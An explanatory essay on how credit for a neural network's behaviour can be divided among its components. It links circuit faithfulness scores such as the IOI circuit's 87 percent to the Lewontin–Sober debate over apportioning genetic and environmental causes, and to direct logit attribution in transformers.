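# Apportioning causal responsibility among interacting neural network mechanisms

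## What it means to say that a circuit explains 70 percent of a behaviour

Apportioning causal responsibility among the mechanisms of a neural network means dividing the credit for something the network does among its internal parts. The problem comes up mostly in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that a person can follow. Their usual result is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out a particular behaviour. They often say that the circuit explains a percentage of the behaviour, such as 70 percent. Whether the rest of the network accounts for the other 30 percent depends on how the researchers measured the percentage and on whether the effects of the parts add up.

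### The parts of a transformer

Most circuit research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that list, called the residual stream. In every layer, components read from the stream and add their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original list and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads, several of which run side by side in each layer, move information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into logits, one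 score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads. It is tiny by present standards, but researchers still test methods on it. For example, *MechRL* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning agent that searches it for circuits.

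### Two names and a drink

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave the founding example of a circuit in a language model. It studied a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated many such prompts from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects.

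"Interpretability in the Wild" scores the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

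Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give two reasons for preferring the logit difference to the probability of the correct name. The logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as whatever machinery establishes that a name should come next at all. It is also close to linear in the residual stream. A component that always writes one unit in favour of "Mary" moves the score by one unit, whatever the other components have written. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

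To find out which heads matter, researchers ablate them, which means replacing a component's output with some other value, running the rest of the network, and seeing how the behaviour changes. The replacement value, called the baseline, is commonly zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on a head's usual output as a constant offset.

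They used averages instead, taken over a second set of prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice. A head's average output over these prompts still contains information about the sentence's grammar, but not the fact that a name has repeated. An average over the original prompts would have kept that fact, because a name repeats in every one of them. The ablated model therefore still has the information it needs to predict that a name comes next, and the experiment tests only which components pick the right one.

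Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that feed those, and so on towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes. Together the heads list the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

| Class | Number of heads | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about a token to the position after it |
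| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
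| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Write against the name they attend to, which lowers the score |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are out of action |

The table lists only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running in all of their main experiments, although ablating all the MLP layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. The circuit is therefore an account of which heads matter when the MLPs are working.

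### Where the 87 percent comes from

To test the circuit, they kept its 26 heads running at the token positions where each plays its part, and ablated all the other heads and positions. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to 3.10. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the resulting score, the logit difference recovered, as a formula:

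logit difference recovered = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference) × 100

For the IOI circuit this gives 3.10 ÷ 3.56 × 100, or about 87 percent, though Miller and colleagues found that the figure is sensitive to details of the ablation. A score of 100 means that the circuit alone has the same logit difference as the whole model, and a negative score means that it favours the wrong name. Scores can exceed 100 because some components reduce the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues ablated the two negative name movers along with everything outside the circuit, the remaining 24 heads reached a logit difference of 4.07, or 114 percent of the full model's.

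This score measures faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Logit difference is one way to quantify it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers also compare the circuit's whole output distribution with the model's. Faithfulness remains the standard test, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still examines it on the IOI circuit, among other reference cases.

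A faithful circuit can still leave out much of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who finds one and ablates the other will measure perfect faithfulness, even though the account omits half of the working mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which means that the circuit should contain all the components that matter, including those that act only when others fail. To test this, a researcher ablates the same set of the circuit's heads in the isolated circuit and in the full model, then compares the two logit differences. If the circuit is complete, they stay close whichever of its heads are ablated. In the imagined model, ablating the whole known circuit makes them diverge, because nothing is left running in the isolated circuit while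 the full model still has an intact duplicate.

The IOI circuit did well on this test when Wang and colleagues picked heads at random or a class at a time. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, which is nearly the circuit's entire logit difference. They also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads and with fewer induction and duplicate token heads. Its logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, but the test showed it to be incomplete even when heads were picked at random.

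### Kept alone or taken away

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) outlines how research moved from hand-built circuits in GPT-2 small to automated search, and then to circuits made of learned features, which are finer units than heads and which researchers extract with an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. Recent papers still report percentages. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies how models of three to four billion parameters learn a labelling rule from examples in the prompt, and reports that 60 percent of the effect of a change of class passes through one group of attention heads. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), which studies sign errors in mathematics, reports that the best single attention head has under 7 percent of the joint effect of the MLP layers. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports the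 percentage drop in the logit difference when the most important head is ablated. In two small Qwen models the drop is more than 100 percent because the logit difference changes sign.

"This circuit explains 70 percent" can mean that 70 percent of the behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It can also mean that ablating only the circuit destroys 70 percent of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these two experiments can give very different results, and use logic gates to show why.

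Suppose two components feed an OR gate, which gives the right output if either of them works. When both are broken, restoring either one brings the behaviour back in full, so each explains 100 percent by the "kept alone" reading. When both are intact, breaking either one doesn't change the behaviour, so each explains zero percent by the "taken away" reading. With an AND gate, the results swap because the behaviour needs both components, so restoring only one has no effect and breaking either one removes the behaviour.

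Real circuits show the discrepancy too. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) ran both experiments on one circuit. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and measured how much more probability it placed on endings above 32 than on the others. The full model scored 81.7 percent. Their baseline was the same sentences with a start year ending in 01. When they fed this baseline to everything outside the circuit, the model kept 89.5 percent of its original score. When they fed it to the circuit instead, the score fell to −36.6 percent, a loss of about 145 percent of the original. The loss is this large partly because the baseline pushes the model towards years that are too early, as well as silencing the circuit. Still, the two experiments give different figures for how much of the behaviour belongs to the circuit,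 89.5 percent and about 145 percent.

### Four measurements on two components

We can describe both experiments with a value function v(S), where S is any subset of the components under study. The function gives the behaviour measured when the components in S run normally and the others under study are ablated. In the IOI experiment, the components under study are attention heads at particular token positions. The value of v(S) is 3.56 when S contains all of them and 3.10 when S contains only the circuit. The MLP layers are not under study, so they run normally throughout.

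An invented model has two components under study, A and B. There are four possible selections, so there are four measurements to make.

| Components running normally | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Neither | v(none) = 0 |
| A only | v(A) = 3 |
| B only | v(B) = 2 |
| A and B | v(AB) = 4 |

With both components running, the logit difference to be explained is 4. A alone produces 3, or 75 percent of it, and B alone produces 2, or 50 percent. If we instead measure by removal, ablating A from the full model lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2, a loss of 50 percent, and ablating B lowers it from 4 to 3, a loss of 25 percent.

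| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 75% | 50% | 125% |
| Measured by removal | 50% | 25% | 75% |

Neither row adds up to 100, though nobody has made a mistake and the measurements contain no noise. The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the components:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) = 4 − 3 − 2 + 0 = −1

Together, A and B reach 4, one less than the 5 that their separate effects add up to. This negative interaction is called redundancy, and it means that each component matters less when the other is present. It is why adding up the effects of each component alone gives 5, which is one too many, and adding up the drops from removing each component gives 3, which is one too few. With a positive interaction, or synergy, each component matters more when the other is present, so the first total is too low and the second too high. If the interaction were zero, the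 effects would be additive, meaning that the joint effect would equal the sum of the separate effects, and both methods would give A 60 percent and B 40 percent.

The same arithmetic applies if A is a whole circuit and B is the rest of the network. A's 75 percent is then its logit difference recovered, the kind of score that Wang and colleagues reported. The rest of the network produces 50 percent when it runs without the circuit, so we can't conclude from the circuit's score that the rest is responsible for the other 25 percent.

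Rescaling the percentages to total 100 does little to settle A's share, because the result depends on which row is rescaled. The "acting alone" row gives A 60 percent, and the removal row gives it about 67. Another method is to switch the components on one after the other and credit each with the increase it brings, which always adds up to the full 4. If A goes first, it gets 3 of the 4 units, or 75 percent; if B goes first, A gets only 2, or 50 percent. The four measurements don't determine which should go first. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders, which gives A 62.5 percent, a different figure again.

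## Why shares are undefined when causes interact: Lewontin and Sober

Biologists and philosophers had already argued for decades over sums like these, when they debated how much of a person's height or intelligence is due to genes and how much to environment. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that a statistical analysis attributes to genetic differences. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen put the heritability of IQ scores at about 80 percent and concluded that environment could not account for the gap between the average scores of black and white Americans.

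*The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) argued that such shares are no guide to causes. Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist, began with the practical objection that people were wrong to infer from a high heritability that changing the environment would have little effect on a trait. A trait can have a heritability of 100 percent in a population today and change completely when the environment does. Otherwise, he pointed out, inherited disorders of metabolism could never be treated.

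### Bricks and mortar

Lewontin saw a conceptual mistake behind the practical one. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can fairly measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and what proportion from water, or to divide a man's height into inches due to genes and inches due to environment. He held that when causes interact, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each of them a quantity of the individual result.

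He did not object to asking which of two alternative causes is at work. A doctor may want to know whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene of large effect or from many common genes of small effect, since the treatment and the risk to future children may differ. Genes and environment are not alternatives in this sense, because everyone develops from both. People therefore cannot be divided into a group whose height is genetic and a group whose height is environmental.

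### From causes to variance

The standard way round the problem is to change the question. Instead of asking how much of one person's height is due to genes, researchers ask how much of the person's deviation from the average goes with a deviation in genes. They write the deviation as a sum:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + error

Y is the individual's measured trait, or phenotype, and m is the population average. G is the average for everyone with the same genotype, and E is the average for everyone in the same environment. GE, the interaction term, is the average deviation from m among people who share both the genotype and the environment, minus the sum of the separate deviations of G and E from m. The error term is the remainder, such as mistakes in measurement.

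Analysis of variance squares each term and averages the squares over the population. If genotypes and environments occur independently, these averages add up to the total variance, so researchers can report each one as a percentage of the total.

Lewontin objects that the equation is true by definition. It would balance for any causal process, because GE and the error term absorb whatever the other terms miss. It also measures genes and environment only in units of the phenotype. If (E − m) is small, the trait may be insensitive to the environment, or everybody in the population may live in much the same environment, and we can't tell which from the equation. G and E are also averages over the people in the population, so they change when the mix of people changes. Lewontin therefore called the analysis local, meaning that it describes one population at one time.

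### When the population changes and the law does not

A small example shows how far the percentages can move. Suppose the phenotype equals g × e, with no error term, where g is a genetic factor, e is an environmental one, and each is either 1 or 3. If both values of each factor are equally common and the factors are independent, the four combinations are equally common.

| | e = 1 | e = 3 | Average |
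|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| g = 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The genotype averages are 2 and 6, each 2 away from the overall average of 4, so the genetic variance is 2² = 4. The environmental variance is also 4. For individuals with g = 3 and e = 3, the phenotype is 5 above average. The genetic and environmental deviations account for 2 + 2 = 4 of this, which leaves 1 for the interaction. The interaction term is also 1 or −1 in the other three combinations, so its variance is 1 and the total variance is 9.

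If e is instead 3 in 90 percent of cases and everything else stays the same, the overall average rises to 5.6, and the genotype averages become 2.8 and 8.4.

| | Genetic variance | Environmental variance | Interaction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 3 in 50% of cases | 4 (44%) | 4 (44%) | 1 (11%) | 9 |
| e = 3 in 90% of cases | 7.84 (81%) | 1.44 (15%) | 0.36 (4%) | 9.64 |

The law is still g × e, which treats the two factors alike. But a researcher who sampled the second population would report that the trait is mainly genetic and that genes and environment hardly interact. The phenotype of anyone in that population who moved from e = 1 to e = 3 would still triple.

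We also can't use the percentages to predict what would happen if we removed a source of variation. Lewontin accused Jensen of describing the genetic variance as the amount that would be left if everyone had the same environment. In the first population, that amount depends on which environment everyone gets. If e is 1 for everybody, the variance falls from 9 to 1. If e is 3 for everybody, the phenotypes are 3 and 9, and the variance is still 9, although the environment supposedly accounted for 44 percent of it. Making the environment uniform can even increase the variance. In a population where e is 3 in only 10 percent of cases, the total variance is 3.24, and setting e to 3 for everybody raises it to 9.

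### Norms of reaction

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the causal relation itself, which geneticists call the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the phenotype that each genotype would develop in each environment. The four values in the body of the g × e table are a complete norm of reaction, and they stay the same however many people fall into each cell. On a graph they form two lines, one rising from 1 to 3 and the other from 3 to 9.

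The lines for real genotypes can cross. Lewontin drew a hypothetical pair of genotypes that both do better as the temperature rises, but whose lines cross in the middle, so that neither is better overall. One is always ahead at the cold end, so an analysis of variance in a population that lives mostly there would find a strong genetic effect and very little interaction, the reverse of what holds over the whole range.

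Lewontin had some evidence that such cases are common. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky had measured how well larvae of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* with different fourth chromosomes from a natural population survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. When Lewontin plotted the results, a few genotypes survived poorly at every temperature. For most of the others, survival varied with temperature by different amounts, so their lines crossed. Researchers cannot gather such data for complex human traits because they cannot raise the same human genotype in a range of environments.

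Lewontin thought the analysis of variance reveals causal relations in one case, when the lines on the graph are parallel. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and the difference between two environments is the same for every genotype. This means the effects of genes and environment are additive, so a researcher can measure a difference wherever the population lies on the graph and know it will be the same everywhere else.

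Additivity makes the size of these differences constant. The percentages of variance can still change, because a factor that seldom varies can't produce much variation. Suppose the phenotype were g + e, with each factor again 1 or 3. If both values of each factor were equally common, the shares would be 50 percent each. If e were instead 3 in 90 percent of cases, the shares would be about 74 percent genetic and 26 percent environmental. So even when causes are additive, we should carry the difference of 2 that each factor makes from one population to another, rather than its percentage.

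### Four reasons for assuming additivity

Because so much depends on additivity, Lewontin examined researchers' reasons for assuming it. Some thought it was the simplest hypothesis and should therefore be adopted in the absence of evidence. He called this a prejudice, the belief that a complex system must be separable into parts that produce most of the effect individually and little of it in combination. Some systems do behave that way early on, when strong forces are driving them. As they approach equilibrium, he argued, the separate effects fade and the interactions predominate. He admitted that it isn't clear how this applies to genes and environment.

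Others defended additivity as a first approximation, by analogy with using the first terms of a Taylor series to approximate a curve near a point with a straight line. Lewontin thought this defence was self-defeating, because the line is accurate only near that point, here the population average, and the dispute is about whether the result holds elsewhere.

Finding a small interaction term in an analysis of variance is not an adequate empirical defence of additivity, because the size of the term depends on the population. In the g × e example, the term falls from 11 percent to 4 percent when one environment becomes more common, even though the factors still multiply. Lewontin expected that analyses of populations in a narrow range of environments would usually understate the interaction severely.

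The statistical test for interaction is weak as well. Douglas Wahlsten's *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990) compared several simple models in which heredity and environment interact, and found that analysis of variance often missed the interaction because the test has much less power to detect it than to detect the separate effect of either factor. If ordinary random noise is added to the phenotype in the g × e example, the sample needed to detect an effect is roughly in inverse proportion to the effect's variance. Detecting the interaction then takes about four times as many people as detecting the genetic effect in the evenly mixed population, and about 22 times as many in the population where e is usually 3. A study large enough to find the genetic effect could easily find no significant interaction in either population, and a researcher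 would be wrong to read this as evidence of additivity.

Researchers can also make an interaction disappear by changing the scale. The logarithm of g × e is log g + log e, which is additive. Wahlsten warned that such transformations drastically change the causal model and may conceal relationships of practical use. Raising e from 1 to 3 triples every phenotype, so on the logarithmic scale it has the same effect for every value of g. On the original scale, it adds 2 when g = 1 and 6 when g = 3. If the phenotype is crop yield, a farmer who sells by weight needs to know the effects on the original scale.

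The last ground on Lewontin's list was convenience, and here he named Jensen, who had drawn a hypothetical norm of reaction for IQ in which genotypes keep the same ranking in every environment and genetic variance grows as environments become richer. Lewontin said there was not a "scintilla of evidence" for this picture, and that its purpose was to discredit people who expected better schooling to reduce inequality.

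### Is a local cause still a cause?

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has defended heritability research against these arguments since 1993. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, examined four of his claims. The most basic is that a local analysis is still an analysis of causes, because something is a cause if differences in it make a difference to the outcome in a particular setting. Oftedal agreed. In the population where e is usually 3, most of the variation comes from differences in g, and it would be odd to deny that this is a causal fact about that population.

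She explained the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When someone presses a key and the cursor moves, the pressure on the key triggers the movement, but the wiring and software make it possible. A heritability study looks for triggering causes and treats background conditions such as the wiring as fixed. Sesardic was content with that because much of science works this way. Lewontin worried about what happens when those conditions change, as when a government reforms its schools.

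Sesardic also claimed that results should carry over to similar populations, even without additivity. Oftedal doubted that anyone could tell which environments are similar for a trait such as IQ. The relevant conditions might vary between families in the same social class, and a small difference in environment could have a large effect. In the g × e example, reducing the proportion of people with e = 3 from 90 to 80 percent lowers the genetic share from 81 to 68 percent, and whether those results count as similar depends on how they will be used.

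Oftedal found that Sesardic had no positive evidence on his third point, whether additivity is rare. He cited researchers who said that interactions in human behaviour were hard to find, but several of them had merely followed the custom of ignoring interactions. The plant and animal experiments suggest that additivity is rare, though Oftedal considered it an open question whether they apply to human behaviour.

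She accepted that heritability studies have uses. Sesardic's example was cancer research, where they can help single out factors that deserve further study. Lewontin's claim that the analysis has no use therefore goes too far, but it still doesn't follow from high heritability that spending money on schools is futile.

### Contribution and difference made

The discussion of variance doesn't explain what makes it possible to divide a single effect among its causes, whether the effect is the wall built by Lewontin's bricklayers or one person's height. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) addresses this question with the example of a particle accelerated by both gravity and electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force from the masses involved, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force from the charges. A physicist can calculate either force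 without knowing the other, and because both are forces, they add. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, and we can answer by examining the particle's own situation.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, distinguished two things that such a question might mean. One is how much of the effect each cause contributed. The other is how much difference each cause made, which is how much the effect would change if some specified alternative replaced the cause. For the particle, the two are the same if the alternative to gravity is no gravity, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

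How much a cause contributes to an effect can differ from how much difference it makes, as another of Sober's examples shows. Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but if he had held his fire, Watson would have shot Moriarty instead. Holmes's bullet alone killed Moriarty, yet his decision to shoot made no difference to whether Moriarty died.

Sober applied the distinction to the height of a person called Jane. He set out what her height would be with her actual genes and environment, and with an alternative to each. The table below has the same form as his, but the heights are invented.

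| | Jane's environment | Alternative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Jane's genes | 180 cm | 165 cm |
| Alternative genes | 170 cm | 155 cm |

Jane would have been 10 cm shorter with the alternative genes and 15 cm shorter in the alternative environment. Relative to these alternatives, her environment made more difference to her height than her genes did.

The two differences account for only 25 cm of Jane's 180 cm. The other 155 cm is the height she would have reached with the alternative genes in the alternative environment, and that also took both genes and an environment to produce. The table gives no way to divide the 155 cm between them, so we can't conclude that her environment contributed more.

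In Sober's view, we can say how much each cause contributed only if both deliver a common unit, as gravity and electricity both deliver force and two bricklayers both deliver bricks. Genes and environment have no such unit for height. They would if bodies grew by accumulating "height particles", some from the genes and the rest from the environment. We could then count the particles in Jane's body and say exactly how much of her height each had supplied.

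### Why additivity is beside the point

Lewontin held that we can divide an effect among its causes only if the causes are completely independent. Sober agreed that nobody can say how many centimetres of Jane's height came from her genes, but he disagreed about the reason. He held that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for dividing an effect among its causes in a single case like hers.

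Additivity isn't sufficient. Jane's table is additive, because the alternative genes reduce height by 10 cm in either environment and the alternative environment reduces it by 15 cm with either set of genes, but we still can't say how much of her 180 cm came from her genes. Additivity also isn't necessary for the question about difference. If the height in the bottom right corner were 175 cm instead of 155, genes and environment would interact strongly, but Jane's genes would still have made a difference of 10 cm and her environment one of 15 cm, because those answers use only the other three cells.

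Additivity isn't necessary for contribution either. Suppose one bricklayer lays 300 bricks a day when working alone and another lays 200. Together they get in each other's way and lay only 400, so they interact as A and B did in the earlier example, where the values were 3, 2 and 4. We can still watch them and count the bricks each man lays. If the first lays 220 of the 400 and the second 180, their contributions are 55 and 45 percent. We couldn't calculate those figures from the totals of 300, 200 and 400, because the totals don't show how many bricks each man laid when they worked together.

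Lewontin's two original examples therefore differ in two ways. The man mixing mortar and the man laying bricks interact, since neither can build a wall without the other, and their contributions also have no common unit. Lewontin thought the interaction prevents us from dividing credit for the wall between them, whereas Sober attributes this to the missing unit.

Whether Jane's genes or her environment made the greater difference depends on facts that aren't about Jane. If the alternative environment were only slightly worse than hers, so that she would have reached 175 cm in it, her genes would have made the greater difference, even though her own growth would be unchanged. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) quotes Sober's conclusion that "even if causality is local, the magnitude of causality need not be." Here "local" means confined to the individual case,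 as the forces on the particle are, whereas Lewontin calls a result local when it holds for only one population.

### One formula for both questions

Robert Northcott thinks Sober's two questions are the same. He measures the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus the level with some alternative in its place, keeping background conditions as constant as possible. In his view, contribution and difference made seem distinct because the alternative changes.

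He illustrates this with an invented field of corn, giving the height in centimetres for each combination of plant strain and fertiliser.

| | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive strain | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| Normal strain | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| Cheap strain | 135 | 105 | 75 |

A plant of the Expensive strain that received SuperGro grew to 145 cm. It would have had no height without genes, or without an environment that could support life. Compared with their absence, genes and environment therefore each have a strength of 145 cm, which is why biologists say that they are inseparable. Compared with the average of the other options in the table, the fertiliser has a strength of 45 cm and the strain 7.5 cm, so a farmer can sensibly say that fertiliser matters more.

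Like Lewontin, Northcott thinks that analysis of variance is a bad guide to action. His example is a farmer who can afford one improvement. The yield is now 4 units per plant. A new greenhouse would raise it to 6 and a new strain to 8, but both together would reduce it to 2. The farmer should buy the new strain. But analysis of variance compares averages. The yield is 5 with either strain when averaged over the cases with and without the greenhouse, so the strain appears to have no effect, while the greenhouse appears to have one.

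Northcott says that anyone following the analysis must therefore choose the greenhouse. This overstates the case a little, because the average yield is lower with the new greenhouse (4) than with the old one (6), and squaring the deviations hides the direction of that difference. The full analysis would also attribute 80 percent of the variation to interaction, which is a reason for caution. But the central criticism holds, because the averages necessarily include the yield with both improvements, which is irrelevant to a choice between them.

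Northcott's measure works whether or not causes interact, and it applies to a single plant as easily as to a field, but it doesn't produce shares of a whole. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, gives a version that divides a cause's strength by the total effect. For the same corn plant, this version assigns 100 percent each to genes and environment when it compares them with their absence. When it compares them with the other options, it assigns 31 percent to the fertiliser and 5 percent to the strain, which leaves most of the height unassigned. Northcott accepts this and argues that we can apportion responsibility for an individual plant's height, but that there is no single correct apportionment, because every answer depends on the alternative chosen.

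It is less clear that Northcott's formula captures contribution. The first bricklayer laid 220 of the wall's 400 bricks, but the wall would have had 200 if he had stayed at home, so his strength compared with absence is 200. The formula does give 220 if we hold the second bricklayer to the 180 bricks he laid that day. Northcott does something similar with Holmes, whose shot has a strength of 1 if we hold fixed that Watson doesn't shoot, and 0 if we suppose that Watson would have taken his place. But to hold the second bricklayer to 180 bricks, we must already know who laid which bricks.

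### Whether causing comes in degrees

Other philosophers disagree about whether one thing can be more of a cause than another. Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it can, and points out that people often rely on the idea, for instance when they ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) reject the idea as misguided, partly because rival measures of degree give very different results.

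Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, takes a position between them. Suppose Alice and Bob surround a tree by joining hands around it. Alice can't surround the tree more than Bob, because surrounding is all or nothing, but if her arms are longer, she contributes more to the surrounding. Kaiserman thinks causing works the same way. A driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm may together cause a crash, and one may contribute more than the other, even though neither caused a separate part of it.

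This is a direct challenge to Lewontin, because the drunkenness and the rain interact and have no common unit, yet Kaiserman gives them shares that always total 100 percent. He asks how probable the effect would be given each cause by itself, then divides each probability by their sum:

share of cause C = P(effect given C) ÷ sum of P(effect given each cause)

Kaiserman's main example is a committee of four whose chair has two votes and whose other members have one each. They all vote against replacing some old equipment, which later injures an employee. Three of the five votes are enough to block the replacement, so the chair and any one other member could have done so together. Kaiserman supposes that each member had a 50 percent chance of voting this way. The chance of blocking the replacement was then 87.5 percent given the chair's vote, and 62.5 percent given one ordinary member's vote.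 If those two votes together caused the injury, the chair's share is 0.875 ÷ (0.875 + 0.625), or about 58 percent, and the other member's is about 42 percent.

The formula thus gives definite shares for causes that interact, although Kaiserman stresses that these shares depend on context, including which facts we hold fixed. The shares also depend on how likely the other causes were. If every member had been 90 percent likely to vote against replacement, the two probabilities would be 99.9 and 98.1 percent, and the chair's share would fall to 50.5 percent, even though the chair would still have two votes and the other member one.

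## Where a transformer adds its parts and where it multiplies them

Sober's condition for dividing an effect among its causes was that they all contribute in a common unit, as two bricklayers both lay bricks. A transformer meets this condition at its last step. Every component that writes to the final token's residual stream adds a vector to it, and the model converts the sum of those vectors into logits. We can therefore express each component's contribution in logits. But components also change what later components write, much of it through multiplication and other non-additive steps.

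### Counting logits

Researchers call this count direct logit attribution. Let c_k be the vector that component k adds at the final token, with the token's original embedding counted as one more component. The final stream is then:

X = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n

The model normalizes X before computing logits from it. It subtracts the mean of X's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation s, and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. A token's logit is the dot product of the result and that token's vector of learned weights, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products.

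All of these steps are linear except the division, because s depends on the whole stream. If we hold s at the value it had when the model ran, the logit difference splits into one term per component, apart from any constant bias terms. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, use a formula equivalent to this one:

direct effect of component k = (c_k · d) ÷ s

Here d is the direction in the stream that favours the correct token over the wrong one. It already includes the learned weights and the subtraction of the mean.

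Suppose c_k · d is 4 for the embedding, 6 for an attention head and −2 for an MLP layer, and s is 2. Dividing by s gives direct effects of 2, 3 and −1, which add up to a logit difference of 4. The head's share is 75 percent, and the MLP's is −25 percent because its output lowers the logit difference, as the outputs of the negative name movers do in the IOI circuit. Each direct effect depends only on the component's own output and the shared scale. The shares are therefore contributions in Sober's sense, and they always total 100 percent.

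*When Parts Are Greater Than Sums* (2024) decodes the output of each head and MLP separately, measures its accuracy, and reports that individual components can outperform the full model. This is possible because the other components may push the sum towards wrong answers.

The same kind of sum can describe a vector instead of a logit. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) splits transformer embeddings by type of component and reports that multi-head attention accounts for only 30 percent of them. The paper therefore questions whether studying attention alone can explain what transformers do. That question is reasonable, but the 30 percent is a share of a vector and doesn't include attention's effect on what the MLP layers receive.

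### Needed, with no direct effect

A component can be necessary even if its direct effect is zero. Consider a prompt that contains "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model should continue with "Sally". A previous token head writes into the residual stream at the earlier "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the end of the prompt, an induction head uses this information to attend to "Sally" and copy it to the output.

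The previous token head's output at "Sally" is not in the final token's stream, so its direct effect on the logits is exactly zero. But without that output, the induction head couldn't find the right token. The previous token head can therefore determine whether "Sally" gets any logits without contributing any directly, which is the reverse of Holmes's shot.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish the ways one attention head can feed another, through the later head's queries, keys or values. Comparing the current token's query with each token's key determines where the head attends, and the values hold the information it moves. If an earlier head changes only the values, the two heads act together like a single head, moving information in two steps. If it changes the queries or keys, it affects where the later head attends, and the pair can't be reduced to a single head in this way. Much of the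 effect of the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit comes from changing the name movers' queries.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that if we add a vector to the stream at one layer, every later component receives a different input and may write something different, so the final stream doesn't simply change by the vector we added. It also notes that we can write the activations of any network, even one without a residual stream, as a sum over its layers by giving the last layer a weight of one and all the others zero. This resembles Lewontin's complaint that the equation for variance balances regardless of how the causes act.

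The objection rules out using the sum to predict what an intervention, such as removing a component, will do. The terms still correctly record what each component added. The note accepts that the model's predictions have a simple linear relation to the last layer, and direct logit attribution needs little more than that.

### Normalization and attention scores

Even at the last step, the sum is exact only while s stays fixed. If we ablate the head in the invented model, the remaining components sum to 4 − 2 = 2 before the division. With s still at 2, the logit difference falls from 4 to 1, and this loss of 3 is the head's direct effect. But the head's output also contributed to the spread of the stream. If s falls to 1.6 without it, the logit difference is 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25, and the loss is 2.75. The other components' outputs haven't changed, but dividing them by a smaller s increases their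 effect on the logit difference, which is one cause of self-repair.

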